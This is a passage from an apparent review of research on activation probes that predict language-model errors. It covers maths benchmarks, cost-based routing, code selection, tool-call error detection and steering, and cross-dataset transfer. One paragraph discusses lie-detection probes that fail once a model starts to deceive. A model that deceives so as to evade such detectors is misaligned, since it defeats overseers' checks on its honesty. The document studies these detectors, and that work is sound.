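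| Benchmark | Test questions | AUROC, low reasoning | AUROC, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 |

On MATH, the probe didn't get worse. The largest fall was on AIME, where the model missed only two of the 30 questions at the high setting, so the AUROC depends entirely on how the probe ranked those two. The same problem affects the finding that a small neural network recovers much of the lost signal, with an average AUROC of 0.76. The network beat the linear probe only on AIME (0.858 against 0.375) and did worse on MATH and GSM8K.

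The decline on AMC is better evidence, because the model still got several hundred of those questions wrong. One plausible reason for the decline is that when a model reasons for longer, more of what determines the outcome happens after the prompt. If so, signals measured before generation will be less useful for models that reason at length, though the MATH result doesn't fit this explanation.

The AMC questions also have difficulty ratings based on the results of human students. Probes predicted these ratings better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. But a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did. This partly answers the doubt Kadavath and colleagues raised about their own predictor, because the probe picks up more than how hard a question is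 for people. A different language model reading the same question might still predict the failures equally well.

On code, the activations added less. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes on LiveCodeBench programming tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of five programs passed the tests. For three models with three to seven billion parameters, the probes scored 0.81 to 0.91, and a classifier that used only the words of the task scored 0.83 to 0.86. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.71, again slightly higher than the word-based classifier. Di Cicco compared a code probe only with prompt length, a weaker baseline.

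### Sending questions to different models

An operator with several models can use these predictions to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and gave each question x to the model i with the highest value of

p(i, x) − λ·c(i)

where p is the probe's predicted chance of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.08, and an expensive one has p = 0.90 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1, the expensive model wins by 0.800 to 0.792. With λ = 0.2, the cheap one wins by 0.784 to 0.700.

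These are the results on MATH, with costs calculated from a hosting company's prices:

| Option | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe routing, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe routing, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Routing with perfect knowledge | 95.7% | $6.44 |

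The paper's main result is that routing matches the accuracy of the best single model, GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, at a 70% lower cost. But using the medium setting for every question would save about as much and lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. A fairer test routed questions between a 7-billion-parameter maths model and GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting. Routing then matched the accuracy of the medium setting alone and cost 17% less.

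Routing can also raise accuracy. With λ = 0, it was more accurate than any individual model and cost a third less than the high setting. It didn't help on GSM8K, where the small maths model was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper. The operator also has to keep all five models running, because each one must process the question before its probe can score it. Routing still falls far short of perfect routing, so the predictions could be much better.

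### Choosing a correct program

Tests are the usual way to check whether a program works, but they take time to write and run. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in the activations that could replace tests. In one of their example tasks, adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a program that wrongly used the odd positions than to a correct one.

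In one study, researchers gave each of four models, with seven or eight billion parameters, pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. They subtracted one program's activation from the other's in each pair, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. To test this direction, they used it to score four programs for a new task, one of them correct, and picked the program with the highest score. On BigCodeBench, which has realistic tasks that use many software libraries, this method picked the correct program 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random choice. On the easier HumanEval tasks, it succeeded 41% to 61% of the time, compared with 30.6% for random choice. Picking programs by the models' stated confidence gave inconsistent results, succeeding at most 41% of the time on either benchmark.

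Selecting programs by token probability gave the correct one only 5% to 6% of the time on BigCodeBench. This is probably because the correct programs were the benchmark's own reference solutions, while other language models had written all the incorrect ones, and language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text. The direction may therefore partly separate reference solutions from machine-written code instead of correct code from incorrect code.

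A second experiment removes this difference by having each model rank ten programs it had written itself. On BigCodeBench, the direction learned from the benchmark's own pairs did worse than random choice for all four models. For Mistral, the top-ranked program was correct on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 3.5% for a random one. A direction learned from a few tasks where a single model had written both the right and the wrong programs beat random choice for three of the four models. Few of these differences are statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if authorship had contaminated the first experiment.

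On HumanEval, choosing programs with the benchmark's own direction raised Qwen's accuracy from 64.5% with random choice to 85.1%, but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%. Qwen could also reach 85.1% by writing one program at a lower temperature.

For most of its larger gains, the paper counts a task as solved if any of the top three or five programs works. Comparing this with a single attempt favours the ranking method, because several attempts succeed more often than one even without a ranking. A developer would also still need tests to find out which program works.

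### Wrong tool calls

A detector that reads a model's activations can check an agent's tool call before the call runs. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 750 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and a program labeled the resulting calls as correct or as one of six kinds of error. The researchers dropped four models that made too many mistakes.

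The detector's usefulness depends on the kind of error. Ordinary software can reject a call that is badly formed, lacks a required argument or has text where a number should be. It can't easily catch a plausible but wrong value, such as the wrong date. Wrong values were the most common error in most of the models, occurring in about 3% to 9% of all calls.

The probes read the last token of the call. Most had AUROCs above 0.80, and scores were about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for models with about 8 billion parameters. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

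A large part of this result could come from the programming language of the request. The benchmark has 600 requests in Python and 150 in Java or JavaScript. Llama-3.3-70B got 96% of the Python requests right but only 64% of the others. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, a detector that flagged all the Java and JavaScript requests and no others would have an AUROC of 0.77 for this model, and between 0.68 and 0.79 across the 14 models. Yeats and colleagues don't report results for each language. They did find that probes trained on three kinds of error could detect the other three, with AUROCs above 0.75 for many models. They took this as a sign of a general representation of correctness, but the programming language could explain part of it too.

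The results on the second dataset, 35,781 Python requests from a collection called Glaive, are more convincing. Probes on five smaller models scored 0.92 to 0.98, and only slightly lower when wrong values were the only errors in the test. But probes trained to find wrong values on either Glaive or the leaderboard's requests reached at most about 0.75 on the other.

False alarms would be a serious problem in use. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls on the leaderboard, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. If 10% of a large model's calls are wrong, the probes would flag 90 wrong calls and 306 correct ones out of every 1,000. At that 34% rate, an agent that makes ten correct calls would trigger at least one false alarm 98% of the time, assuming the alarms are independent.

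*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, a study from Amazon, describes how a detector could work inside a running agent. The detector takes the last layer's activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket, and passes them to a small neural network that scores the call. If the score is above a threshold, the agent can block the call, ask the user, or try again. The study measured how well the detector classified calls on tasks such as loan calculations and discounts, but not what happened after it flagged one.

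The paper states that its detector catches more of the bad calls than repeated sampling does, but its comparison table doesn't support this. For the detector it gives averages over right and wrong calls together, and for the sampling methods it gives figures for wrong calls alone. The paper's detailed results allow a proper comparison, here with the method that checks whether repeated calls agree:

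| Model | Wrong calls caught by the detector | Wrong calls caught by repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 45% |

Repeated sampling caught more of the wrong calls for two of the three models, and it almost never flagged a correct one. This comparison is uncertain because, judging by the accuracy figures, the share of wrong calls differed between the sampling tests and the detector's test, at least for Llama and Qwen. The detector's weakest result was on Qwen-7B, where only 34% of the calls it flagged were wrong. Its overall accuracy there was 74%, lower than the 83% it would have reached by flagging nothing. The detector does, however, take less computation than sampling.

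### Changing the decision to use a tool

Steering has worked better on tool decisions than on mathematics. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied how an agent chooses whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. For each common type of mistake, such as calling a tool when it should have declined, they found a direction in the model's activations. They used a probe to decide, for each request, whether to shift the activations along one of these directions. On 548 test requests, this corrected 92 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong decisions and made 13 correct ones wrong.

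Changing a choice among four actions may be easier than correcting a calculation that the model got wrong. However, a net gain can hide many new errors. Steering Phi-3.5-mini gave a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but the probe also triggered on 93 decisions that were already right, and steering made 52 of them wrong.

An intervention can also move the model from one wrong action to another. Qwen3-8B called a tool on 87 test requests that it should have declined. Steering stopped 52 of these calls, but the model declined only 38 of those requests and took a different wrong action on the other 14. Even so, Qwen3-8B was the only one of three models to pass the test Li and Li had fixed in advance. None of 59 random directions of the same strength did as well, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered.

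Li and Li got almost the same net gain on Qwen3-8B by adjusting the model's output scores for the four actions, although fewer of the changed decisions ended at the right action, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. Their results therefore don't establish that the activations are necessary for the gain. They also found that probes were about equally accurate across the middle layers, while steering worked much better at some layers than at others, so a developer can't use a probe's accuracy to choose where to intervene.

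## Does the link hold across models and datasets?

Researchers can build a working probe for almost any open model they try. But a probe trained on one dataset usually loses accuracy on another, and it can do no better than chance when the task changes. Some of the highest published scores come from benchmarks whose prompts reveal the answer. All the evidence here comes from benchmarks, and in several studies the model only read answers prepared by someone else instead of generating its own.

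### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a developer trains a probe on one model's answers to trivia questions. Several things can change after that:

- New questions: the model answers other trivia questions from the same collection.
- New dataset: the questions still ask for facts, but they come from another source and may cover other topics, such as obscure towns.
- New task: the model solves maths problems or summarises documents instead.
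- New model: a different model writes the answers.

Most published AUROCs are measured on a held-out part of the training dataset, so they test only new questions from the same dataset. An operator will usually face at least a new dataset, because users don't take their questions from a benchmark.

### Moving to a new model

A developer can't reuse one model's probe weights on another model. Each weight applies to one position in the activation, and that position means different things in two separately trained models. The activations may also differ in length. They have 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B.

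The earlier toy probe, with weights (4, −4) and constant −2, assigned an 88% chance of error to the wrong answer, (4, 3), and a 12% chance to the right answer, (3, 3). Suppose we copy this probe to a second model that stores the same two quantities in the opposite order. The wrong answer becomes (3, 4), for a total of 12 − 16 − 2 = −6 and a 0.2% chance of error, while the right answer stays at 12%. The probe now ranks the wrong answer as safer than the right one, even though the second model contains the same information.

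Small changes to the same model can matter too. In *Grounding Probes*, accidentally loading a model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

The usual solution is to train a new probe for each model. This takes little computation. In *Grounding Probes*, processing 15,090 answers and fitting the probe took 14 to 50 minutes per model. Labelling is probably more work, because a new model makes different mistakes and someone has to mark its answers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple difference of averages needs few labels. On trivia, 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

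Probes work on a wide range of models when retrained for each one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained separate probes for 12 models from six families, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored between 0.792 and 0.935, averaging 0.879. On TruthfulQA, it scored between 0.634 and 0.874.

The other solution is to let one model read another's text. In *Grounding Probes*, a reader model processes the source documents, the question and the finished answer once, without writing anything, and the probe uses the reader's activations. The probe therefore stays valid whichever model wrote the answer, even a closed one. The test used RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the parts of each answer that the documents didn't support. With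 four reader models, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894.

The best reader's score ranged from 0.811 on GPT-4's answers to 0.916 on a Llama 2 model's. Its average over the six writers was 0.857, lower than its 0.894 on all answers together. The writers' hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a probe does better on the combined test just by rating the less reliable writers' answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

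The researchers also retrained the probe without one model's answers and then tested it on those answers. On average, this made almost no difference, and they estimated the possible drop in performance at about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues found similarly small drops when they applied their probes to other models' text. But all six models that wrote the answers in RAGTruth date from 2023, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

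Such a probe has no access to the writer's uncertainty, so it relies on what the reader can recognise in the text. A simpler method is to ask the reader whether any part of the answer lacks support. In *Grounding Probes*, this gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same reader. However, the readers were small, and the researchers tried only one, untuned prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a basic language-model judge was competitive with popular detectors on benchmarks of this type, so a better judge might close much of the gap.

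*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few learned vectors to the model's input to make errors easier to detect from its activations. The probes remained effective in tests across models, but were still difficult to transfer between very different datasets.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

A probe can fail on new data because its original score came from a flaw in the benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such flaws by running 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few on 11 other models. They report that four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. They describe the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as live-generation benchmarks.

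The main check is a text-only control that never uses the model. It counts the words in an answer and in the reference answer, gives rare words more weight, and measures how closely the weighted counts match. If the reference is "Hartford", the answer "Hartford" scores 1 and "New Haven" scores 0, without the control using any facts about Connecticut. On HaluEval, this control reached an AUROC of 0.98. If a method based on activations scores about the same, it may only be detecting which answer matches the reference in the prompt.

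These are some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not given |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Variance of activations over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
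| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is less impressive when compared with the control. DRIFT fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. This drop is better evidence of a leak than the control, which needs the reference answer and would do well on many tests with short answers, whether or not they leak. A leak may not explain the whole drop of 0.34, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on purpose, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored only 0.54 on the original version, so a leak doesn't help every method.

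The second check is a permutation test. The researchers shuffled the labels marking test answers as right or wrong 30 times and recalculated the AUROC each time. The shuffled AUROCs should average about 0.5, and a real AUROC far above them is unlikely to be luck. But the test can't detect a leak, because shuffling breaks any link between a method's scores and the labels, including one created by a leak. One method had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on HaluEval, apparently because of the leak, and its shuffled average was exactly 0.5.

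On HaluBench, the two supervised probes scored 0.91, while nearly all the methods that use no correctness labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the latter near chance, which is too harsh for a score of 0.67 on 500 answers. The bigger problem is that all of them scored below the text-only control, which reached 0.77 in the paper's results table. The paper's text reports about 0.50 for the control on live-generation data, which would put the supervised probes 0.41 ahead, but their lead on HaluBench is about 0.14.

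A language model produced HaluBench's labels, so the scores of both the probes and the text-only control may partly reflect patterns in how that model assigns labels.

The tested models probably didn't write the HaluBench answers either. The paper gives a single split of 250 passes and 250 fails for all 12 models, which would be unlikely if each model had written its own answers. The highest score on HaluBench, 0.97, also came from a method that the paper says needs prepared answers. If so, the models were reading text from another source, and this result is closer to *Grounding Probes* than to a test of a model's own mistakes.

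### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table, scores on RAGTruth range from 0.39 to 0.78, but they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and regard this as a limit set by the dataset. The paper doesn't explain why its conclusions omit the highest score, which came from a classifier trained on how much the activations vary across ten answers to the same question. *Grounding Probes* also reached 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, so the dataset itself can't be limiting scores to 0.57.

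Too little training data is one likely reason for the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had at most 400 labelled answers for training, and DRIFT's classifier takes 49,164 numbers per answer. Even with the 15,090 answers in *Grounding Probes*, a probe on the full activations scored almost 1.0 on its training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test data. Stronger regularisation, or compressing each activation to 512 numbers, closed most of that gap. However, 400 answers were enough for 0.91 on HaluBench, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation.

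Another possible explanation is that the labels don't match the answers. People labelled answers from six models, none of which is among the 12 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. If they had Llama-3.3-70B write new answers but kept the old labels, scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising. The paper doesn't make clear which answers they used. In *Grounding Probes*, predicting from answer length alone gave a score of 0.664 on the full RAGTruth test set, so 0.46 and 0.47 look oddly low for trained probes.

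The paper has other inconsistencies. For example, DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table meant to verify them. The fall on HaluEval is large enough to take seriously, but the RAGTruth result isn't good evidence that probes fail when models answer from documents.

### From trivia to other facts, and to maths

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested all these changes except a new model, using the models' own answers. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they took the activation at the end of the question and computed the difference between the averages for correctly and wrongly answered TriviaQA questions. They then applied this direction unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The ranges cover all six models:

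| Test questions | Direction in the activations | Question-text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New TriviaQA questions | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

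On new trivia questions, the text classifier did better than the direction in the activations for five of the six models. But on questions about people and cities, the direction did better for every model, often by more than 0.10. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, and that didn't help with birth years. The activations contained more general information about whether the model could answer.

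The direction does not always outperform the other methods. On the medal questions, the text classifier did better for the Qwen model, although the paper describes the direction as the strongest method there. On simple arithmetic, asking Llama-3.3-70B how confident it was scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal works poorly on mathematical reasoning. Their table supports a narrower claim, that the direction worked well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on problems that take several steps. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor, which was trained on trivia, also did well on arithmetic. The models in the Moreno Cencerrado study solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, perhaps because the prompts didn't ask for written reasoning. The result might differ for models that work through a problem before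 answering, although a measurement taken before the first word would miss later errors.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, also trained on TriviaQA and tested on the models' own answers. They used only the questions from HaluEval, without its prepared answers or supporting passages, which removes the leak. Their third dataset, PopQA, asks about less well-known subjects. These are the AUROCs of their probes, which are small neural networks:

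| Model | New TriviaQA questions | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The probes' performance fell only slightly on HaluEval but more on PopQA, where part of the drop may be due to how the answers were labeled. The models' responses to ambiguous PopQA questions were often requests for clarification, which the grading program counted as errors.

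To keep the probe from relying on shortcuts such as answer length, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. Ordinary probes that predicted correctness at the end of the answer did better on new TriviaQA questions for two of the three models. On the other datasets, the ordinary probes did worse in five of six cases, scoring 0.61 to 0.69 on HaluEval and 0.54 to 0.64 on PopQA. The two designs also read different tokens, so the added labels may not be the cause of these differences.

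All these scores are modest. With normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.70 means catching about 30% of errors at a 10% false-positive rate.

### Larger changes of task

*Grounding Probes* trained its probes on three tasks in RAGTruth (answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text) and tested them on HaluEval's prepared answers. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue, which was not a training task, and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The scores on summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.17 even though the probes had been trained on summarising, so training on a task evidently doesn't guarantee that probes will do as well on the same task in another dataset.

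Hussain and Kantarcioglu found much worse transfer. They trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five, and 21 of the 30 combinations scored between 0.45 and 0.55. They say that probes transfer within one type of benchmark but not between prepared answers and live generation. Yet their best result, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, which they put in different groups.

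Three of the probes scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, so an operator using one of them would mostly flag correct answers. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the same table lists DRIFT at 0.804 when trained and tested on HaluBench, but the main results list it at 0.915.

A probe can also fail to transfer between parts of a single answer. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory on computer science topics. They checked the author, title, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) against a database, and used a language model with web search for unclear cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

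The researchers then fed Qwen2.5-32B its own references, with a tag around each field, and trained a linear probe for each field. On new references, the probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, so a probe that detects invented authors is almost useless for detecting wrong years.

Chen, Quan and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. But the probes may also have learned which names or numbers tend to be wrong. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.830, and that early the activation still mostly reflects the token itself. A probe that has learned which years are often wrong would not work on surnames, even if the model also has a more general error signal.

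*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) reports much better transfer between tasks, but only with prepared multiple-choice answers. For each answer option, the method records how every token's activation changes from one layer to the next. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, then judges whether the option is correct. The paper reports accuracy instead of AUROC, so its figures aren't comparable with the others in this section.

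The researchers trained the network on one of eight datasets at a time, then tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on the others. On average, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for a linear probe on the middle layer. Its accuracy was 79% after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but 53% after training on BoolQ, which has only yes-no questions.

The network trained on ARC-Challenge got 96.9% on BoolQ, which is hard to believe when the one trained on BoolQ itself got 85.1%. Damirchi and colleagues' own comparison gives mixed support to their claim that the good transfer comes from using changes between layers instead of the activations themselves. Raw activations transferred better from ARC-Challenge (84% against 79%), equally well from a set of easier science questions, and worse from a third dataset. The gain over the linear probe may come mainly from using every token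 and layer. Damirchi and colleagues left to future work whether the gain holds on answers the model writes itself.

### One error direction or many?

Researchers also disagree about how simple the error signal is. Aiersilan found that a linear probe, which uses one fixed direction, is enough to capture it, as did Lee and colleagues. In Aiersilan's tests, linear probes scored 0.904 to 1.000, and small neural networks rarely scored more than 0.01 higher. But Bhandari and colleagues found that neural networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on new TriviaQA questions, and concluded that a single direction misses part of the signal.

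Two differences between the studies could explain this conflict. Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan used prepared answers and models with seven or eight billion parameters, while Bhandari and colleagues used the models' own answers and models with two or three billion. Prepared right and wrong answers may differ in some simple way that a linear probe can find.

The added word in the study by Bhandari and colleagues also puts linear probes at a disadvantage. Their probe has to give a high score to the first and last of these cases and a low score to the other two:

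| Answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Yes |
| Right | False | No |
| Wrong | True | No |
| Wrong | False | Yes |

Suppose the activation separately encodes whether the answer is right and which word follows it. A linear probe can only add a points for a right answer and b points for "True", so the four cases score a + b, a, b and 0. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any a and b, because the probe ranks half the pairs correctly. A neural network can combine the two facts and solve the task perfectly, so it could outperform the linear probe even if the model represented correctness along a single direction. The linear probes in the study still reached 0.61 to 0.71, so the activations must contain some direct information about whether the word fits.

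The same ability lets a neural network use the shortcuts that the design was meant to remove. If long answers are usually wrong, it can learn to match "False" with long answers and "True" with short ones. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may do something like this.

They also tested how many dimensions the signal needs in the Gemma model by keeping only the directions along which the TriviaQA activations varied most and retraining the network. With 64 directions instead of 2,304, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.72 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.58 on PopQA. With 16, they detected no signal on PopQA. They conclude that transfer to rare facts needs many dimensions, but the procedure ranks directions by how much the activations vary, not by how well they predict errors. Even a signal along a single direction would be lost with 64 directions and recovered with 256 if that direction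 ranked 200th. This is plausible, because Lee and colleagues found that their error direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variation.

So none of these studies settles whether the signal is linear in answers that a model writes itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted errors in such answers fairly well with a single direction taken from TriviaQA, but they didn't compare it with a neural network on the same activations.

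There is better evidence that the most useful direction changes with the dataset. Lee and colleagues computed the difference of averages separately for each of their datasets, and the directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12. If activations varied equally in all directions, and each dataset's own direction separated right from wrong answers by 1.4 standard deviations (an AUROC of 0.84), then using one dataset's direction on another would leave a separation of 0.12 × 1.4 = 0.17 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.55. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so this is only a rough estimate, but it is close to the AUROC in many of the failed transfers.

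Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions for their smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular, although those for cities and notable people were more alike. The TriviaQA direction transferred best, probably because TriviaQA's questions cover so many topics. Varied training questions may therefore matter more than a more complicated probe.

Labels from the intended use may matter even more. In *Grounding Probes*, probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers scored 0.879 to 0.894 on new RAGTruth answers, while probes trained on 100,000 to 428,619 general question-answering examples scored 0.642 to 0.723. The larger sets had cruder labels and no source documents, and the two groups of probes also differed in design. When the largest design difference was removed, the probes trained on the smaller set still scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher.

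## Does the signal track truth, or something that usually goes with it?

A probe can predict errors by detecting something that usually accompanies them, such as a hard question or an obscure subject, rather than falsehood itself. In short factual answers, probes seem to detect mainly whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, so they do poorly when a strong association leads the model to a wrong answer. In reasoning tasks, much of the signal probably reflects how hard the problem is. This evidence comes from benchmarks and from small models that researchers trained for these experiments, and the errors that probes miss may be more common with real users' questions.

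### Four explanations of the same score

Each explanation predicts that the detector will make different mistakes:

| What the score measures | Errors it would miss | Right answers it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No particular kind | No particular kind |
| Difficulty | Slips on easy questions | Right answers to hard questions |
| Familiarity | Errors about well-known subjects | Right answers about obscure subjects |
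| Recall | Errors that come from a strong association | Lucky guesses |

On most benchmarks these properties occur together. For example, questions about obscure people are hard, and the model has little stored knowledge about those people. A detector could therefore get a high AUROC under any of the four explanations, and we can only distinguish them using cases where they predict different results.

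Research on lie detection has the same problem. A probe trained only on conversations in which the model cooperates can't separate the true answer from the answer the model is about to give, because in those conversations the two are the same. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), such a probe can score below chance once the model starts to deceive, even though the activations still contain the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) suggests a better test, using statements where truth conflicts with likelihood, with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or with the model's instructions. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier passed a small test of this kind, the flat-Earth example, but the test used only one pair of sentences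 and so is weak evidence.

### Difficulty

Activations contain information about difficulty, since Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted human difficulty ratings from them. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a difficulty probe stayed informative after the researchers controlled for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token. Difficulty readings from different models also seem to measure much the same thing. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found rank correlations of at least 0.926 between the readings of four models, and surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation.

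*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested how much signal remains after accounting for difficulty. Features of the question combined with the model's token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.681, and adding activations raised this by only about 0.05. The study then compared right and wrong answers to the same logic puzzle. The probe ranked 74% of 73 pairs correctly, compared with 52% for the other features. But it may have detected how close the model was to answering rather than whether the answer was right, because in a second set of 237 pairs the right answer came later in the text than the wrong one 78% of the time. Bulut's comparison on maths problems found almost no signal this early when the problem was held fixed.

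### Right and wrong answers from the same association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, tests the recall explanation. Their illustration is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to say that Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as correct, or that he was born there, which is wrong. Since the model reaches both answers in the same way, its activations may look the same too. (The example contains a mistake of exactly this kind. Obama taught law in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

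The birthplace error is called an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned nothing useful about the subject and guesses, for example, that an unknown person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

To sort real errors into these two groups, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens couldn't receive information about that person. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

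JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

This divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the block cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.28. If the block cuts "Portland" from 0.20 to 0.15, the divergence is only 0.002, because the answer hardly depended on the name. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

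The experiment itself didn't ask about cities. It asked for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, with 12,293 prompts in all. Llama-3-8B got 3,506 right, and its errors comprised 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers trained each detector on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for the Llama model:

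| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Person's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

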